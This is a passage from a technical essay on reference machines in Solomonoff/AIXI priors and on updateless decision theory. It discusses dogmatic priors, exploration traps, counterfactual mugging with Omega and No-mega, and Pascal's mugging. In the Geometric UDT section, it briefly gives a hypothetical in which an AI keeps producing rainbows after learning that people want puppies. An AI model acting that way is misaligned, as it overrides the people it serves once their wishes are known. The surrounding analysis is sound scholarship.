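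The result is close to a no-free-lunch theorem, even though the prior favours short programs. Leike and Hutter consider the machine unnatural because it has no program of m bits or fewer. The construction also works only for a lifetime of m steps. If the agent begins to care about what happens after step m, her acts after that step can differ in value.

### The dogmatic prior

The second machine makes an agent obey any computable policy P we like, and it works for agents with unlimited lifetimes. Call the mixture of environments on the original machine the ordinary mixture. Leike and Hutter add an environment H, which behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture would for as long as the agent does what P prescribes. If she ever does anything else, H pays 0 from that step on, forever. The rigged prior is

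½ × H + (ε/2) × the ordinary mixture

where ε is a small positive number. When rescaled to add up to 1, the two weights are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).

With ε = 0.01, H has a weight of 100/101 and the ordinary mixture has a weight of 1/101. Suppose the agent has two levers and P is "always pull the left one", which has so far given a reward of 0.1 each time. The right lever would in fact give 0.9 each time. The table shows the agent's expected reward per step from now on.

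| | Keep pulling left | Pull right |
|---|---|---|
| According to H | 0.1 | 0 |
| According to the ordinary mixture | 0.1 | At most 1 |
| Weighted average | 0.1 | At most 0.0099 |

Even if the ordinary mixture assigned probability 1 to the right lever yielding the maximum, departing from P would be worth less than 0.01, so she pulls the left lever forever. She would depart only if she came to expect less than about 0.01 from obeying P.

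No amount of experience changes her mind while she obeys. By Bayes' rule, an observation shifts weight between two hypotheses only if they assigned it different probabilities, and H assigns the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture to everything that happens to an obedient agent. The odds on H therefore stay at 100 to 1, even after a million pulls. A single pull of the right lever would give a reward of 0.9 and refute H. But by her prior, that experiment has a 99% chance of losing her every future reward, so she correctly maximises expected reward by declining it.

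The rigged machine is close to the original by the standard of the invariance theorem, because it can simulate the original with −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 for ε = 0.01. A forecaster who switched to the rigged machine would therefore lose at most 7 bits in total, whereas the agent at the levers loses 0.8 in reward at every step. An agent that earns rewards by forecasting can also keep losing. Leike and Hutter describe a policy that guesses every third digit correctly and the rest incorrectly. An agent with the matching dogmatic prior gets a third of its guesses right forever, while someone who tosses a coin gets half right.

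Every universal machine gives H some weight, but the rigged machine makes H likely. H's program need not be long if P is a simple policy such as "do nothing", but H's weight on an ordinary machine may still be tiny. If H had one millionth of the total weight, it would lower the value of departing from P by about a millionth of what departing would otherwise be worth, which would change the choice only when two acts are very nearly tied.

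### Scores on rigged machines

In their analysis of Legg and Hutter's measure, Leike and Hutter note that a computable policy can imitate any policy closely enough, because it can store that policy's acts for the first k steps in a table and discounting makes later steps unimportant. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, the rewards after the first 44 steps carry less than 1% of the total weight.

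Some computable policy therefore scores close to the minimum on the original machine. If we give AIXI a dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI will follow it and score close to the minimum too. AIXI can thus be almost as unintelligent as possible when it uses a different reference machine from the intelligence measure.

We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure used to score it. Let a be the first act that AIXI would choose. We build an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the agent starts with a and reward 1 forever if it starts with any other act, and we give this environment 99% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts with another act scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter's proof about Pareto optimality uses the same kind of environment.

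For any computable policy, there is a reference machine on which that policy scores as close as we like to the maximum. This holds for doing nothing, for taking one box whenever a predictor offers two, and for taking both. Someone who answers the anti-predictor objection with a simplicity prior therefore still has to say which machine to use for measuring simplicity, and why.

### Whether rigged machines can be excluded

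Leike and Hutter acknowledge that both of these machines are unnatural, and there is some evidence that ordinary machines behave better. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) tested learning agents on environments defined by random programs in BF, a very small programming language. The agents that the experimenters expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor changes to the language made no qualitative difference. The experimenters called this one data point, but were somewhat encouraged that BF was the first machine they had tried.

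The experiment suggests that dogmatic priors don't arise by accident. It is weaker evidence about close comparisons. Changing from one sensible language to another should preserve an ordering that holds by a wide margin, but it could easily reverse a preference that depends on one or two bits, as the preference for Omega over No-mega may.

Hutter suggested replacing the appeal to what looks natural with a rule that a machine must have a short translation into the reference machine. One can also require a short translation in the other direction. The table gives upper bounds on the lengths of these translations for the two rigged machines, where U is the original machine. The bounds in the last column omit a fixed constant.

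| Rigged machine | Bits needed to run U on it | Bits needed to run it on U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for m steps | m | K(U) + K(m) |
| Dogmatic prior for policy P | −log₂ ε, rounded up | K(U) + K(P) + K(ε) |

The rule excludes the indifference prior, which needs 1,000 bits for a lifetime of 1,000 steps, and Müller's bad machine, which an ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate. But a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 easily satisfies it if P is simple. A stricter limit would weaken dogmatic priors without excluding them. If U had to run on the new machine with at most 3 extra bits, the ordinary mixture would keep at least an eighth of the weight, but a rigged prior could still hold an agent to any policy that she expected to earn more than an eighth of the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter also point out that the rule only moves the problem, because somebody still has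 to choose the reference machine from which we measure the translations.

Müller tried to avoid starting from any particular machine. He noticed that the bad machine can imitate the ordinary one with a single extra bit, while the ordinary machine needs a million bits to imitate the bad one, and guessed that unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate. So he imagined a random walk among universal machines. Feeding a machine one bit can turn it into another machine, meaning that it processes all later input as the other machine would. At each step, a coin toss chooses the bit, unless only one bit leads to another universal machine, in which case the walk takes that bit. If the share of time the walk spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, that value would be a natural weight for the machine.

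The walk doesn't converge to a stationary distribution over machines. Müller showed this by constructing an endless chain of machines in which the first leads to the second with probability 1/2, the second to the third with probability 3/4, the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that enters the chain has at least that chance of never coming back. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

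The walk does settle down on some smaller collections of machines, but then we have to choose a collection, which raises the same problem as choosing a machine. Müller proved that if one collection works, so does any other obtained by consistently renaming the outputs. For example, the state of a gas can be written with the positions of the particles first or the velocities first. Each format makes different states short to describe, and nothing in the gas favours either. Müller argues, but does not prove, that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail for this reason. This doesn't imply that all machines are equally reasonable, but it does mean that anyone who believes a uniquely natural machine exists has to justify that belief.

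Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the need to choose among priors. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that any such average is itself the prior of some universal machine, and that every universal machine's prior is such an average. Averaging therefore leaves the same range of priors, and the choice of machine becomes a choice of weights on machines. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference machine by convention, as a "Schelling point", an option that everyone expects everyone else to choose. Each person's preferred programming language then counts as part of her background knowledge. They show that the machine and the knowledge are interchangeable, because any finite body of data can be built into a machine. Müller's bad machine, for instance, is like an ordinary one whose user has been told to expect a certain string. A convention would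 let people compute the same scores and keep the constants in theorems about prediction small, but it wouldn't give an agent a reason to believe that she is likely to face the environments with short programs on the agreed machine.

### Rewards and punishments treated alike

Leike and Hutter asked what other properties a good machine should have. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, answer that it should have no bias between rewards and punishments. They let rewards range from −1 to 1 and give every environment a twin that reverses the sign of each reward. On a symmetric machine, an environment and its twin have descriptions of equal length. Any universal machine becomes symmetric if each program starts with one of two keywords, POS or NEG, where NEG reverses the sign of every reward.

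An agent who ignores her rewards then scores exactly 0, since she loses as much in each environment's twin as she gains by luck in the environment itself. This is sensible, and it prevents "do nothing" from getting a high score on any symmetric machine. But symmetry doesn't eliminate dogmatic priors. Suppose we add the two keywords to a machine on which H has nearly all the weight, and H gives only rewards of 0 or more. The twin of H gives only rewards of 0 or less. Once the agent gets a positive reward for obeying, she can rule out the twin, and nearly all the remaining weight is on H again.

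Alexander and Hutter suggest a similar treatment for acts, in which relabelling the acts never changes an environment's description length. This is harmless if each relabelling stays fixed for the agent's whole life. She then has no reason to prefer any first act, but she can learn from its result. If we also required equal treatment when the relabelling changes at every step, we would get the indifference prior, and she could never learn anything useful. So symmetry is a plausible principle, but it needs a limit that description lengths don't determine.

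### Exploration and traps

Another remedy is to accept a bad prior and make the agent test it. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) reports that Hutter had expected AIXI to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment, at least on average over time, and that Laurent Orseau disproved this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment, the gap between the reward it can expect and the most that any agent could achieve from the same position shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment, the average of that gap over time shrinks to zero.

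Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, review three agents that meet one of these standards. The first uses Thompson sampling, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also mentions as a remedy for bad priors. She picks an environment at random using her current weights, acts for a while as if it were the real one, then picks again. At the two levers, about one draw in a hundred would come from the ordinary mixture, so sooner or later she would pull the right lever and find that H was false. The second agent, BayesExp, explores whenever she expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which decreases over time. The third, Inq, explores with a probability that depends on how much she expects to learn, and is strongly asymptotically optimal if she discounts future rewards at a constant rate.

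*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that predicts the returns from its acts directly, without modelling the environment, and acts at random on a fixed share of turns. If its hypotheses include the truth about its own returns, and its settings are right, the gap between its expected return and the best achievable one eventually stays below any positive number chosen in advance. No deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can guarantee this in every computable environment when that number is less than one quarter. The agent's guarantee holds for every prior whose hypotheses include the truth about its returns, so the choice of reference machine matters little in the long run.

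These guarantees ignore the rewards an agent can lose by exploring. They compare the agent with the best anyone could do from her current position, so she counts as optimal even if she has fallen into a trap where all rewards are 0. Suppose H is true and the right lever does end all rewards. A dogmatic agent collects 0.1 at every step. An agent who chooses a lever at random on 1% of turns and otherwise pulls left has a 0.005 probability of pulling the right lever on each turn, and less than a 1% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 turns.

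Cohen and colleagues prove that this danger is general. If no course of action leads to near-maximal rewards forever, an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause her own destruction, which would be a serious handicap for a capable agent. This is because any act she has neglected leads to much higher rewards in some computable environment, so she has to keep trying everything to be sure of doing well there too. Leike and Hutter had already objected that BayesExp must take exploratory actions that the agent considers very likely to be extremely harmful.

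How much an agent should explore therefore depends on how likely traps are under its prior. Cohen and colleagues propose letting a mentor do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, sometimes hands control to the mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and stops handing over control. In a simple test environment, Mentee did better than both its mentor and earlier asymptotically optimal agents. Someone still has to supply a mentor who knows which levers are safe, so the agent depends less on its prior but more on the mentor's knowledge.

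Exploration also requires repeated opportunities. An agent who met Newcomb's predictor every day could learn how it responds by taking one box on some days and both on others. Nesov's agent meets Omega only once, after the coin has landed, so she cannot find out by experiment what No-mega would have paid.

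## Which state of knowledge supplies the prior

Nesov's agent can't experiment on predictors, but by the time she chooses, she has learned that Omega exists and is asking her for money. Many readers think this lets her ignore No-mega. One of them wrote in Caspian's thread that the probability of Omega existing is then about 1, while the probability of No-mega existing is still almost zero.

Another reader replied that followers of UDT aren't supposed to update. If the agent may use the fact that Omega has appeared, she may also use the fact that the coin landed tails, and then paying just loses her $100. If she may use neither fact, she still has to weigh Omega against No-mega. To reach the usual answer, she has to use what she knows about Omega and ignore what she knows about the coin.

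### Omega without the coin

Let p be No-mega's share of the two beings' combined weight before the agent learns anything. The table compares the two policies under each combination of facts she might take as known. It uses Nesov's stakes and assumes that No-mega is certain to give refusers $10,000.

| What she takes as known | Advantage of paying over refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither Omega nor tails | 4,950(1 − p) − 10,000p | Pay if p is below about 0.331 |
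| Omega only | 4,950 | Pay |
| Tails only | −100(1 − p) − 10,000p | Refuse |
| Omega and tails | −100 | Refuse |

"Tails only" is an odd state of knowledge, since she would have to know how Omega's coin falls without knowing whether Omega exists. But it helps show how narrowly the usual recommendation applies, because she should pay at every value of p only if she takes Omega's existence as known and the coin's result as unknown.

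People can be in that position. If Omega explained the game a minute before uncovering the coin, the agent could use that minute, when paying was still worth $4,950, to commit herself. In Nesov's story she never gets that minute, and Nesov has said that this is the whole point of the case. The state of knowledge in which one would commit to paying is therefore hypothetical.

Formal accounts of updatelessness don't specify which facts to set aside. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), choosing a policy doesn't have the desired effect unless the agent also stops conditioning on its observations. Omega's arrival is one of those observations. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defines an updateless follower of EDT as someone whose policy is best "with respect to some prior", and each row of the table supplies a different prior.

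### Demski and Nesov on how much the prior matters

Commenting on the November 2020 post that gave Omega and No-mega equal weight, Demski agreed with the writer that UDT might recommend almost anything in a given situation, depending on the prior. He thought the prior matters much more for UDT than for CDT or EDT. A follower of EDT who gave No-mega too much weight can disregard it once she meets Omega, but a follower of UDT keeps acting on the mistake.

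He also observed that such interference is more likely when the problem itself is less probable. A No-mega half as likely as Omega is enough to make refusing better. If the agent gives Omega's game a prior weight of one in a trillion, No-mega needs a weight of only one in two trillion. If Omega's game had a weight of one half, No-mega would need about a quarter, which is much harder to believe. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* accordingly limits its praise of UDT to well-defined problems "with high probability in the prior". Demski still thought it most useful to ask what UDT recommends when nothing outside the stated problem interferes, provided people remember that something might.

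Nesov replied that CDT and EDT are just as sensitive to their priors. He said we fail to notice because we idealise ordinary problems in a familiar way, removing everything outside them. His example of a possibility we neglect for CDT is a refrigerator falling from the sky onto the experimental apparatus. His example for UDT is an agency that won't fund the experiment unless the results are politically acceptable, when the experimenters know this and have no scientific integrity. Both can happen, but he thought it equally unreasonable to include either in a model.

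This seems right as a rule for building models, but his own examples differ in a way that favours Demski. Once the experiment has ended without a falling refrigerator, the experimenters can stop thinking about refrigerators. The agency, however, affects what they do even if it never intervenes.

Nesov also asked why an agent should set aside her knowledge of the coin but not her knowledge of the thought experiment. He answered that there is no reason for the distinction, because under UDT an agent would ideally set aside all knowledge and commit to a policy for every eventuality. But if she sets aside only her knowledge of the coin, she is left with a problem she can solve, and if she notices this, she will commit to paying. By the same reasoning, she should commit to refusing where she knows that a No-mega operates.

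That is a good reason for someone writing a textbook problem, but for an agent with money at stake, the ease of a calculation is no evidence that No-mega is rare. The post contains much the same complaint, that it is unclear how paying would follow from UDT unless the prior favours Omega before anyone has met it.

### Whether UDT updates anyway

A third participant argued that UDT already takes account of Omega's appearance, because agents who follow it often act as if they had updated. Suppose an agent gives a 75% chance to a world where a sign offers $5 for pressing a red button, and 25% to a world where it offers $5 for pressing a green one. She sees the green sign. She still gives the red world three times as much weight, but what she does on seeing the green sign has no effect there, so she presses green. Similarly, the participant argued, her response to seeing Omega strongly affects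 worlds with Omega but has very little effect on worlds with No-mega.

The original poster answered that there is only one decision, whether to pay Omega on tails, and that No-mega responds to exactly that decision.

He is right about the structure of the case. In the button example, what she earns in each world depends only on what she does after seeing that world's sign. Suppose instead that someone in the red world plays No-mega's role by giving an extra $5 to people who would press red even on seeing the green sign. Pressing green on the green sign is then worth 0.25 × 5 = $1.25, and pressing red on it is worth 0.75 × 5 = $3.75, so a follower of UDT presses red on seeing the green sign.

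The commenter then agreed that she would influence such worlds, but argued that they have little weight because a No-mega who reasons about Omega takes longer to describe. This may be true, but it is an argument that p is small. If p is small, she should pay even when she takes neither fact as known, and Omega's appearance gives her no further reason to pay. In Caspian's thread, someone had already given up a similar argument after realising it assumed that a person's response to Omega matters only in worlds where Omega exists.

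### How far back to go

One could instead take the prior from the moment someone adopts the theory. Demski defended a view like this on LessWrong against Chris Leong, who asked why a person should pay if Omega is already in front of her and she never had a chance to commit. Demski replied that people think about decision theory to guide what they do later. Someone choosing now how to make later decisions expects paying to do better on average, because she doesn't yet know how any coin will land.

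He accepted that an agent that follows UDT will refuse if its prior already includes the result of the toss. He thought only builders who knew the result themselves would have reason to make such an agent. An agent might reasonably refuse a few times before settling on a policy of paying, but it shouldn't refuse forever.

Leong objected that the argument is circular, since the average includes the winnings on heads, and whether those should count is the point in dispute. Demski thought leaving them out would be circular too. Leong still accepted updateless reasoning, but because of a different case, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. In it, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives the agent $10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who always pays ends up $9,900 richer either way, and one who never pays gets nothing, so paying is better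 without averaging over the two outcomes.

This is a strong reason to set aside what she knows about the coin, but it doesn't give her a reason to keep what she knows about Omega. A No-mega could just as well reward people who would refuse in this game. Demski's appeal to the moment of adoption doesn't give her a reason either. Someone who adopts UDT today has met neither being, so her answer depends on p, although she may use everything she has learned about how people and predictors behave. Someone who adopts it after listening to Omega also knows that the coin landed tails, and refuses. In Nesov's story, there is no time when she knows about Omega but not about the coin.

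The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has some sympathy for following policies one would have wanted to commit to, but doubts that anyone knows which state of knowledge to judge them from. If we rewind our knowledge, he asks, should we stop at childhood or before birth? As children, many people held religious beliefs they now reject. It is unclear what a soul waiting to be born would know, or what probability it would assign to entering a world where 2 + 2 = 5. It may also be that nobody has ever held the required state of knowledge, because it combines knowledge of Omega's game with ignorance of the fact that decided it.

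Even if we had chosen a position, Carlsmith sees no way to tell what it recommends. It might favour paying the driver who rescues you from the desert, or refusing to get into his car, to discourage your younger self from careless trips. It might favour burning yourself as an offering to "the average of all logically impossible Gods". The joke about Gods resembles the anti-predictor objection, since someone who knows nothing about the world has to weigh every being that might reward or punish her.

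Philosophers who study belief call a prior held before all evidence an "ur-prior". Schwarz proposes to evaluate the design of a belief-forming robot from a rational ur-prior free of contingent information. Omega's existence and the result of the coin toss are both contingent, so an updateless agent who used this standard would set aside her knowledge of both, and whether she paid would depend on p. The standard is also somewhat indefinite. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, finds that different authors have understood rules based on ur-priors differently, and that the different versions solve different problems.

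### Priors that change

A follower of UDT might also commit to a policy before she has thought of every relevant possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) examines this with a game of chicken in which Alice plays against a predictor that moves first. If she would dare whatever happens, a normal predictor foresees this and swerves, and her payoff is 0. If she would swerve on seeing the predictor dare, it dares, and her payoff is −1. A "crazy" predictor always dares, and if she dares too, her payoff is −10. If the chance of a crazy predictor is c, always daring has an expected payoff of −10c, compared with −1 for swerving when the predictor dares, so it is the better policy only when c is below one tenth.

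Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors until she sees this one dare. Macé and colleagues want her to decide what probability she should have given them at the start, then follow the policy that is best under that corrected prior. This differs from ordinary updating because she doesn't use the predictor's move as evidence about which type it is. By the same advice, someone who committed to paying Omega before she had heard of No-mega would add No-mega to her original prior and pay only if p was below 0.331.

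Macé and colleagues leave open how to set the corrected prior. The principle of indifference, which they use as an unrealistic example, gives each kind of predictor a probability of one half. With that prior, both Alice and the person who meant to pay Omega would change their plans. A rule called reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratios between the old probabilities, so heads and tails would stay equally likely, but it doesn't determine the probability of the newly considered possibility.

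Revising a prior can also leave Alice worse off. A normal predictor can dare on purpose to make Alice think of crazy predictors. If her corrected value of c is above one tenth, she swerves and gets −1, whereas a stubborn Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always prevent this and also follow the policy that is best under the corrected prior. They prefer to let Alice lose a little to such predictors.

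Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives another reason to let the prior change. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance of waking up in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward people whose policy is to update. She wakes up on Earth and meets Omega. If the lizards' reward is large enough, UDT tells her to refuse, even though she can see that she isn't in Lizard World. The lizards are anti-predictors, and Demski thinks that a prior broad enough to learn from will contain many such worlds. A reader pointed out that EDT has a similar problem, since an agent might avoid apples all her life because she expects a god to reward her for it after death. Demski answered that UDT has this problem as well as its own.

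As a possible remedy, Demski describes an agent who follows UDT with a prior that includes her older observations but not her recent ones. Every observation eventually enters the prior. He illustrates this with an Omega who comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. An agent who strictly follows UDT pays forever, while an agent with the moving prior eventually stops. He doesn't claim that rationality requires this.

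The moving prior gives a principled reason to keep what the agent knows about Omega and set aside the coin result. If Omega has been famous for years and the coin landed this morning, the agent's prior includes Omega but not the result. People who tell such stories often add that Omega has a long, well-documented record, and Demski suggests that this background matters more than it seems to. But the reason doesn't apply to Nesov's case as stated, because the agent learns about Omega and the coin together.

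A reader of the essay proposed being updateless about physics while learning about logic. That wouldn't separate Omega's existence from the coin's outcome either, since both are physical facts. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues more generally that no rule independent of one's beliefs can decide when an action should depend on new information. Letting it do so helps in some situations and leaves the agent open to exploitation in others, and the weight given to each kind of situation depends on the prior.

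Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) tries to limit the damage from a bad prior by treating the prior's hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. He illustrates the damage with an AI that gives equal odds to people valuing puppies and people valuing rainbows. Rainbows are worth 100 if people value them, and puppies are worth 90 if people value them. If the utility under each hypothesis also depends on what the AI would do under the other, always making rainbows has an expected value of 100, compared with 95 for making whatever people turn out to want. An AI that follows UDT will therefore make rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

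Demski's scheme models the choice of policy as a bargain among hypotheses, where the fallback if bargaining fails is what an agent who updates would do. The agent picks the policy with the largest product of gains over this fallback across the hypotheses, so it does at least as well under each hypothesis as it would by updating. Demski calls the weights that would justify this policy a "fair" prior, to distinguish them from the agent's original "honest" prior.

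No trade would be possible between the Omega and No-mega hypotheses. An agent who updates refuses to pay on tails, so under the fallback she already gets the $10,000 if the No-mega hypothesis is true, and any chance of her paying would reduce that. She therefore refuses for any p above zero. If heads and tails count as separate hypotheses, she refuses even without No-mega, because paying loses money under the tails hypothesis. Demski acknowledges that the scheme works badly when hypotheses are exact opposites. Here the answer depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses, which is no easier to justify than a choice of which facts to set aside.

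### Sets of priors

If nothing justifies one value of p over another, an agent might decline to choose one. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that the aim of performing well gives little guidance about what to believe, so we also need principles that don't rest on success, such as indifference or Occam's razor. They see no reason, once we accept such principles, to insist that a rational agent must have precise probabilities.

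*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* measures the gains and losses from this. In one experiment, two levers give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the agents don't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent, which prepares for the worst case, didn't assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents did. The table gives the median loss compared with the best policy for someone who knew which world they were in. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the act with the highest expected reward.

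| Share of risky worlds | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian, accurate prior | Bayesian, prior of 1% when the share is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | Not applicable |

Without a prior, the agent avoided the harm a badly wrong one would have done, but in mostly safe worlds it lost about a hundred times as much as it would have with an accurate prior.

The infra-Bayesian update rule resembles UDT. When an observation rules out a branch, the agent adds what it would have earned there to the value of what remains. Under this rule, someone who sees tails still counts Omega's payment on heads. But the rule treats all observations alike, so when Omega appears, she also still counts what No-mega would have given her. She again takes neither the coin's result nor Omega's appearance as known, but now with a range of values for p instead of a single one.

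If p may lie anywhere from 1% to 50%, paying guarantees her an average of at least $2,475 and refusing guarantees at least $100, so she pays. If the range is 10% to 90%, paying guarantees $495 and refusing guarantees $1,000, so she refuses. If the range is 0 to 100%, neither policy guarantees anything. She can do better by randomising if both beings pay in proportion to her chance of doing what they reward. Paying Omega with a probability of about 0.669 then gives her an average of about $3,311, whichever of the two exists.

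## The argument that anti-predictors are more complex than predictors

An agent whose decision depends on p, No-mega's share of the two beings' combined weight, may look for a reason to think that p is small. In the LessWrong thread *Does UDT *really* get counter-factually mugged?*, a commenter says that someone with a broad prior should pay beings like Omega because they are more likely to exist than beings like No-mega. He doesn't explain why they are more likely, but a later exchange gives a reason, which is that No-mega takes longer to describe.

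The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A follower of UDT should use a simplicity prior, in which each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight.
2. No-mega's rule is about how people would answer Omega, so a description of No-mega contains a description of Omega and something more.
3. A description that contains more is longer, so No-mega has less weight than Omega.
4. No-mega's prize isn't large enough to make up for the difference in weight.
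5. Paying Omega is therefore the better policy.

The LessWrong user interstice put figures on this in a 2020 exchange with winwonce, whose post had given the two beings equal weight (*All of winwonce's Comments + Replies*). In that exchange, interstice first supposed that Omega and No-mega each take 1,000 bits to describe. But No-mega could take an interest in any possible world, and specifying that it is interested in the world with Omega takes another 1,000 bits. A No-mega that affects the decision therefore has a weight of 2^(−2000), compared with 2^(−1000) for Omega.

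winwonce answered that No-mega need not simulate Omega's world, since we can predict what many programs will do without running them. interstice replied that No-mega must still reason about that world somehow, and that its definition has to include this. The figure for illustration was now 100 extra bits. interstice added that the coin is different. Heads and tails have equal weight, so the agent can't neglect heads in the way she can neglect No-mega.

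The lower figure is easier to believe because both beings can predict people, have money to give away and care about what people would do, and a program has to specify these shared features only once. But nobody has measured the difference, and no general method can prove that a given program is the shortest one for its task. The person who started the earlier thread doubted that we know nearly enough to say which policy UDT would choose under a given prior.

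### How many extra bits are enough

Suppose that No-mega needs d more bits than Omega and pays N dollars to people who would refuse. Paying gains an average of $4,950 if Omega exists and loses N if No-mega exists, and No-mega has 2^(−d) times Omega's weight. Paying is therefore the better policy when

N < 4,950 × 2^d

| Extra bits (d) | No-mega's weight relative to Omega's | Prize above which refusing is better |
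|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $4,950 |
| 1 | 1/2 | $9,900 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $19,800 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | About $5.07 million |
| 100 | About 1 in 10^30 | About $6 × 10^33 |

Caspian's No-mega pays $10,000, so one extra bit of complexity is not quite enough against it, but two are. One bit is more than enough against Newcomb's Revenge, because Revenge would then have only a third of the joint weight, and two-boxing is better only if Revenge has at least about half.

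With ordinary prizes, then, the argument only needs anti-predictors to be slightly more complex than predictors, and the difference can be far less than 100 bits.

### Anti-predictors that never mention Omega

Caspian defined No-mega in terms of Omega's offer, but an agent who pays Omega could lose just as much to a being who has never heard of Omega, such as a Miser who gives $10,000 to everyone who would never hand over money for nothing. The Miser's description may be shorter than Omega's, because it includes only a prediction and a prize, while Omega's has to include a coin, a request for $100, a prediction of what the agent does on tails, and a prize. If the Miser's description were three bits shorter, the Miser would have eight times Omega's weight, and paying Omega would be the better policy only if the Miser's prize were below about $619.

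A description of a whole also need not be longer than a description of one of its parts. A very short program can print every string of a million binary digits, but printing most of those strings individually takes a program of about a million bits. Similarly, the description of a being who examines every possible game and rewards people who keep their money in all of them doesn't need to specify Omega's game.

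The best reply is that "for nothing" takes a lot of detail to specify. Someone whose policy is to pay Omega is $4,950 better off on average, so a Miser who counted this as a return would not penalise her. To penalise her, the Miser must count only what the payment itself causes, and a program that drew this distinction would need some account of causation. This makes the Miser's program longer, though it's hard to say whether it becomes longer than Omega's. A defender could add that a Patron who rewards generosity has an equally short description, but that is a different argument, because it relies on opposite beings cancelling out.

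### Reversing a single test

Omega's program contains a test that releases the money if the agent would pay. Reversing this test gives an anti-predictor, which asks for $100 on tails and, on heads, gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay. The change may take one bit, or none in a language with a word for "unless". An anti-predictor therefore seems hardly more complex than a predictor.

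However, the objection fails if the reversed being is honest. An honest being explains its rule before it asks for money, so the agent can refuse it and still pay Omega. To penalise her for paying Omega, the being would have to identify Omega's game, which probably takes more than one bit.

The complexity argument works better against a being who repeats Omega's speech word for word but pays refusers. The agent can't tell the two apart, so she must treat them alike. Paying costs her an average of $5,050 if she is dealing with the liar, counting the prize she gives up, and gains her an average of $4,950 if she is dealing with Omega. She should therefore refuse if their descriptions have the same length, but pay if the liar's is one bit longer. There is a reason to think it is longer, since a liar needs one rule to announce and another to follow, whereas Omega can announce the rule it follows.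 But the difference may be only a few bits.

### Prizes that outgrow the penalty

The premise that No-mega's prize isn't large enough faces a more general difficulty, known as Pascal's mugging. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger can and will do so is 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he values happy days in proportion to their number. The mugger therefore offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives the offer an expected value of 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

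Pascal named his probability before he heard the offer, so the mugger could choose a large enough prize. Requiring the probability to fall as the prize takes longer to describe doesn't prevent this, as Yudkowsky (2007) explains in *Pascal's Mugging*, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. For example, 3↑↑3 is 3 raised to the power 3³, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many 3s, each the exponent of the one below. A short program can compute 3↑↑↑3, and a simplicity prior penalises only the program's length, not the time or memory it uses, so the stakes can grow far faster than the penalty.

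Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), shows roughly when the penalty for complexity becomes too small to offset the number of lives at stake. If a mugger offers to save a googol lives (10^100), we can reply that his story probably takes more than 332 bits to specify, which reduces its weight by a factor of more than a googol. If he offers to save a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol), the same reply works only if his story takes more than three googol bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

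No-mega can use the same trick. With d = 100 and a prize of a googol dollars, refusing is the better policy unless naming the prize takes another 220 bits. The expression "10^100" takes six characters, or 48 bits in the usual encoding of text.

A defender can answer that Omega's prize can grow as well. For any No-mega who offers a googolplex for refusing, there is an Omega with a shorter description who offers the same for paying, so paying has the advantage at every size of prize. This is a good reply when the prizes are equal. But a No-mega with a slightly longer description could offer a prize far larger than both, an Omega with a still longer description could offer even more, and so on without end. *Pascal's Mugging* warns that, unless such possibilities cancel exactly, any tiny differences that remain will dominate an AI's choice.

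The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that expected utilities can be undefined, which is a worse difficulty than a wrong answer. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) considers an agent who gives some probability to every computable environment that fits her data, and whose probabilities never fall below some positive computable function. A simplicity prior meets this condition. When her utility function is computable, her expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded, meaning that the utility of every outcome lies between two fixed limits.

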